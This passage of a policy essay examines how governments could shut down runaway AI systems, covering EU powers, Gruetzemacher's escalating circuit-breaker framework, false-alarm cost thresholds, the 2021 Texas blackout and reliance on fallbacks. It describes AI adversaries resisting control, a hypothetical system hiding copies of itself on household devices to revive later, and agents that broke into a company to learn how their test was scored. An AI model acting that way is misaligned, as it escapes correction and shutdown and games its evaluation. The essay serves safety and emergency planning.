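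The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission tell the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. National authorities have similar powers over high-risk systems and may give the company up to 15 working days to comply. Like product recalls, these powers suit a persistent defect better than an agent that is already breaking into a computer.

### Circuit breakers and escalation

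Even when it is clear who may order a shutdown, officials need to decide beforehand how much to shut down and whether to wait for approval. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a framework for incidents in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly. If regaining control is impossible, no response plan will help, so the paper recommends strengthening infrastructure to prevent that situation.

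Gruetzemacher treats accidents and adversaries differently. In an accident, AI systems may interact faster than people can follow, for instance by triggering one another, as trading programs do in a sudden market crash. Breaking the connection between them stops the process. He therefore recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset. He models these partly on the rule that halts US share trading when prices fall too fast and on the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor.

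An adversary is an AI system that deliberately works against human control and adapts to what people do. He recommends that officials respond to an adversary by authorising increasingly severe measures one at a time, and keep each in place until they have checked that the threat is gone. More severe measures need approval from a higher authority.

He sorts the measures for both kinds of incident into three classes of severity:

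| Class | Against an accident | Against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0: affects at most one data centre | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, steps that need a person's approval | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system, AI tools that work against it |
| 1: restricts important infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of the national network into separate parts | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, a coordinated international response |
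| 2: shuts down critical infrastructure widely | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutdown of power supplies and factories |

Even after officials stop a system, the incident can start again if they restore the power or the network while a working copy remains. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that has hidden pieces of itself on many household devices, along with a small program that reassembles it once the news reports that restrictions are ending. This is speculative, and the pieces might be too slow to work together. But any hidden copy would create the same problem, so he recommends restarting data centres in a restricted safe mode while staff check them. He adds that officials could leave some restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the affected equipment, at great cost.

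The framework depends on knowing whether an incident is an accident or an attack, but Gruetzemacher excludes detection and verification from it. The agents in the July 2026 attack would have been hard to classify because they worked together to break into another company but, according to METR, did so mainly to learn how their test was scored. Responders who treated this as an accident might have restarted the tests too early.

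### False alarms and the cost of a blackout

As with a single machine, officials should shut a system down only if the probability that the alarm is real exceeds a threshold. But cutting off shared infrastructure does harm C even when the alarm is real, so the threshold is C / H instead of C / (C + H), where H is again the harm that the shutdown would prevent.

Suppose a monitor checks for runaway AI once a day and gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. Over a century, it would give about 37 false alarms. If there is one real emergency in that time and the monitor catches it, any given alarm has about a 1 in 38 chance of being real, or 2.7 percent.

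Stopping one data centre might cost $10 million and prevent $1 billion of harm. An automatic stop is then worthwhile if the alarm has more than a 1 percent chance of being real, a threshold it can meet even though nearly every alarm is false. Cutting the power to a whole region might cost $50 billion and prevent $500 billion of harm. That raises the threshold to 10 percent, and the same alarm no longer justifies a shutdown. These figures are invented, but they support Gruetzemacher's view that circuit breakers suit small shutdowns and are generally a poor choice for Class 2.

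He allows exceptions that deserve more caution. He suggests that if an AI system had cut officials off from the people who control the infrastructure, those people might need standing instructions to shut the infrastructure down without further orders, as a dead man's switch would. But a storm or an ordinary cyberattack can also cut communications, and a shutdown would then add a blackout to the original disaster.

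Gruetzemacher also wants a circuit breaker to cut the power if someone tampers with it. This is sensible for a data centre that only tests models, but if the breaker controlled a city's electricity, a hacker could black out the city just by damaging the breaker.

Texas has experienced something like a Class 2 shutdown. During a winter storm in February 2021, ERCOT ordered utilities to cut off customers to save the grid. More than four million homes and businesses lost power, some of them for days. Water systems lost pressure, and millions of people had to boil their tap water. The state's health department attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them to the cold, but some of these people would have died even with the power on. Some utilities also cut the power to gas facilities that supplied power stations, which made the shortage worse. This helps explain why SB 6 exempts gas facilities.

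The Texas outage lasted days, and a shutdown aimed at data centres might have to last as long. Hospitals usually have emergency generators, as do many waterworks, but so do data centres. If officials cut the grid and wait for a data centre to use up 48 hours of diesel, any hospital with less fuel will lose power first. Tanker lorries could resupply the hospital if fuel depots still have electricity and drivers can get their orders. The risk to hospitals is a further reason for officials to cut the supply inside the data centre if they can get in. Gruetzemacher expects a Class 2 shutdown to affect billions of people through medical care, food and water, and would reserve it for an imminent threat to human control of the world.

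### Finding out who is attacking

Even a justified shutdown may come late if officials disagree about what is happening. Smith and colleagues describe a RAND exercise in which players faced this problem as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on security. The players had to work out what a global cyberattack meant for the United States and discuss the options before recommending a response to the president.

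The attackers in the scenario were rogue AI agents, but the players could not be sure of that. The players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI agent or someone else. For example, a government that blamed China might retaliate against it, while one that blamed a rogue AI might need China's help to shut down copies running there. The players therefore stressed the need to identify the attacker quickly.

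In the timing inequality, identifying the attacker is part of the decision time. Smith and colleagues report a disagreement about responses but did not measure a delay, so their findings do not show how many hours might be lost. An exercise also shows only what people recommend when nothing real is at stake. Still, a government that cannot choose a response until it knows who attacked has to wait for the investigation, and copies of a rogue AI could spread in the meantime.

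A plan can shorten the wait by separating measures that depend on the attacker's identity from those that do not. Isolating an infected data centre makes sense whether the intruder is a foreign spy or a rogue AI, while retaliation depends on who attacked and can wait. Besides a plan, the players wanted faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks and more resilient infrastructure. Many thought current capabilities would not be enough for an attack like the one in the scenario.

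### Dependence raises the price of switching off

The more people rely on a system, the larger C becomes, and the more certain officials must be before they turn it off. TechRadar's article describes large companies that run thousands of models, agents and outside services on shared infrastructure. Shutting down that infrastructure to stop one agent would halt everything else running on it. The article recommends that companies find out which passwords and network paths each agent can use, so that they can revoke one agent's access without shutting down the rest.

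Dependence can also grow until nobody remembers how to manage without the system, which Gruetzemacher calls slow capture. Over several years, people lose the skills to do the work themselves and institutions stop supervising it properly, even if no machine resists shutdown.

People can reduce the harm from a shutdown by preparing fallbacks in advance. Suppose that shutting down a group of data centres would do $10 billion of harm, but would prevent $50 billion of harm if the emergency is real. Officials should then wait until they are at least 20 percent sure that it is. If hospitals, banks and waterworks can switch to backups that reduce the harm of the shutdown to $1 billion, the threshold falls to 2 percent. Officials could then act sooner, on early and uncertain evidence.

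Gruetzemacher makes a similar argument about resilience, which for him includes preparing society for the shutdown itself. He expects decision-makers to authorise a necessary shutdown more readily if they know the harm will be manageable, and he gives priority to food, medicines and backup power. He also thinks a credible shutdown could deter an AI system from trying to take control. The argument about decision-makers is stronger because it assumes only that officials weigh costs, whereas deterrence requires an AI system that estimates its chances and decides they are too poor.

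A fallback reduces the disruption from a shutdown only if it works and does not share the fault. The AI Kill Switch Act could require a developer to move customers to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. But an earlier version might behave in the same way, and in July 2026 OpenAI had to shut down a whole family of related models. A backup in the same data centre will fail in the same shutdown. A British company's backup may also belong to the same foreign cloud provider as its main system. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* argues that Britain needs to rely less on foreign technology as well as gain a power to switch systems off.

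Organisations can find such weaknesses by working without the AI system for a while. A hospital could do so for one quiet shift a month, keeping the system ready to restart if patients are at risk, and record which tasks slow down or stop. This keeps staff in practice and lets officials measure the effects of a shutdown instead of guessing. It also costs money every month to prepare for an emergency that may never come, so a hospital under financial pressure may well drop it unless a regulator insists. The emergency exercises in Sobel's amendment would have tested whether a data centre could receive and carry out a shutdown order, but not whether its customers could manage without its services.
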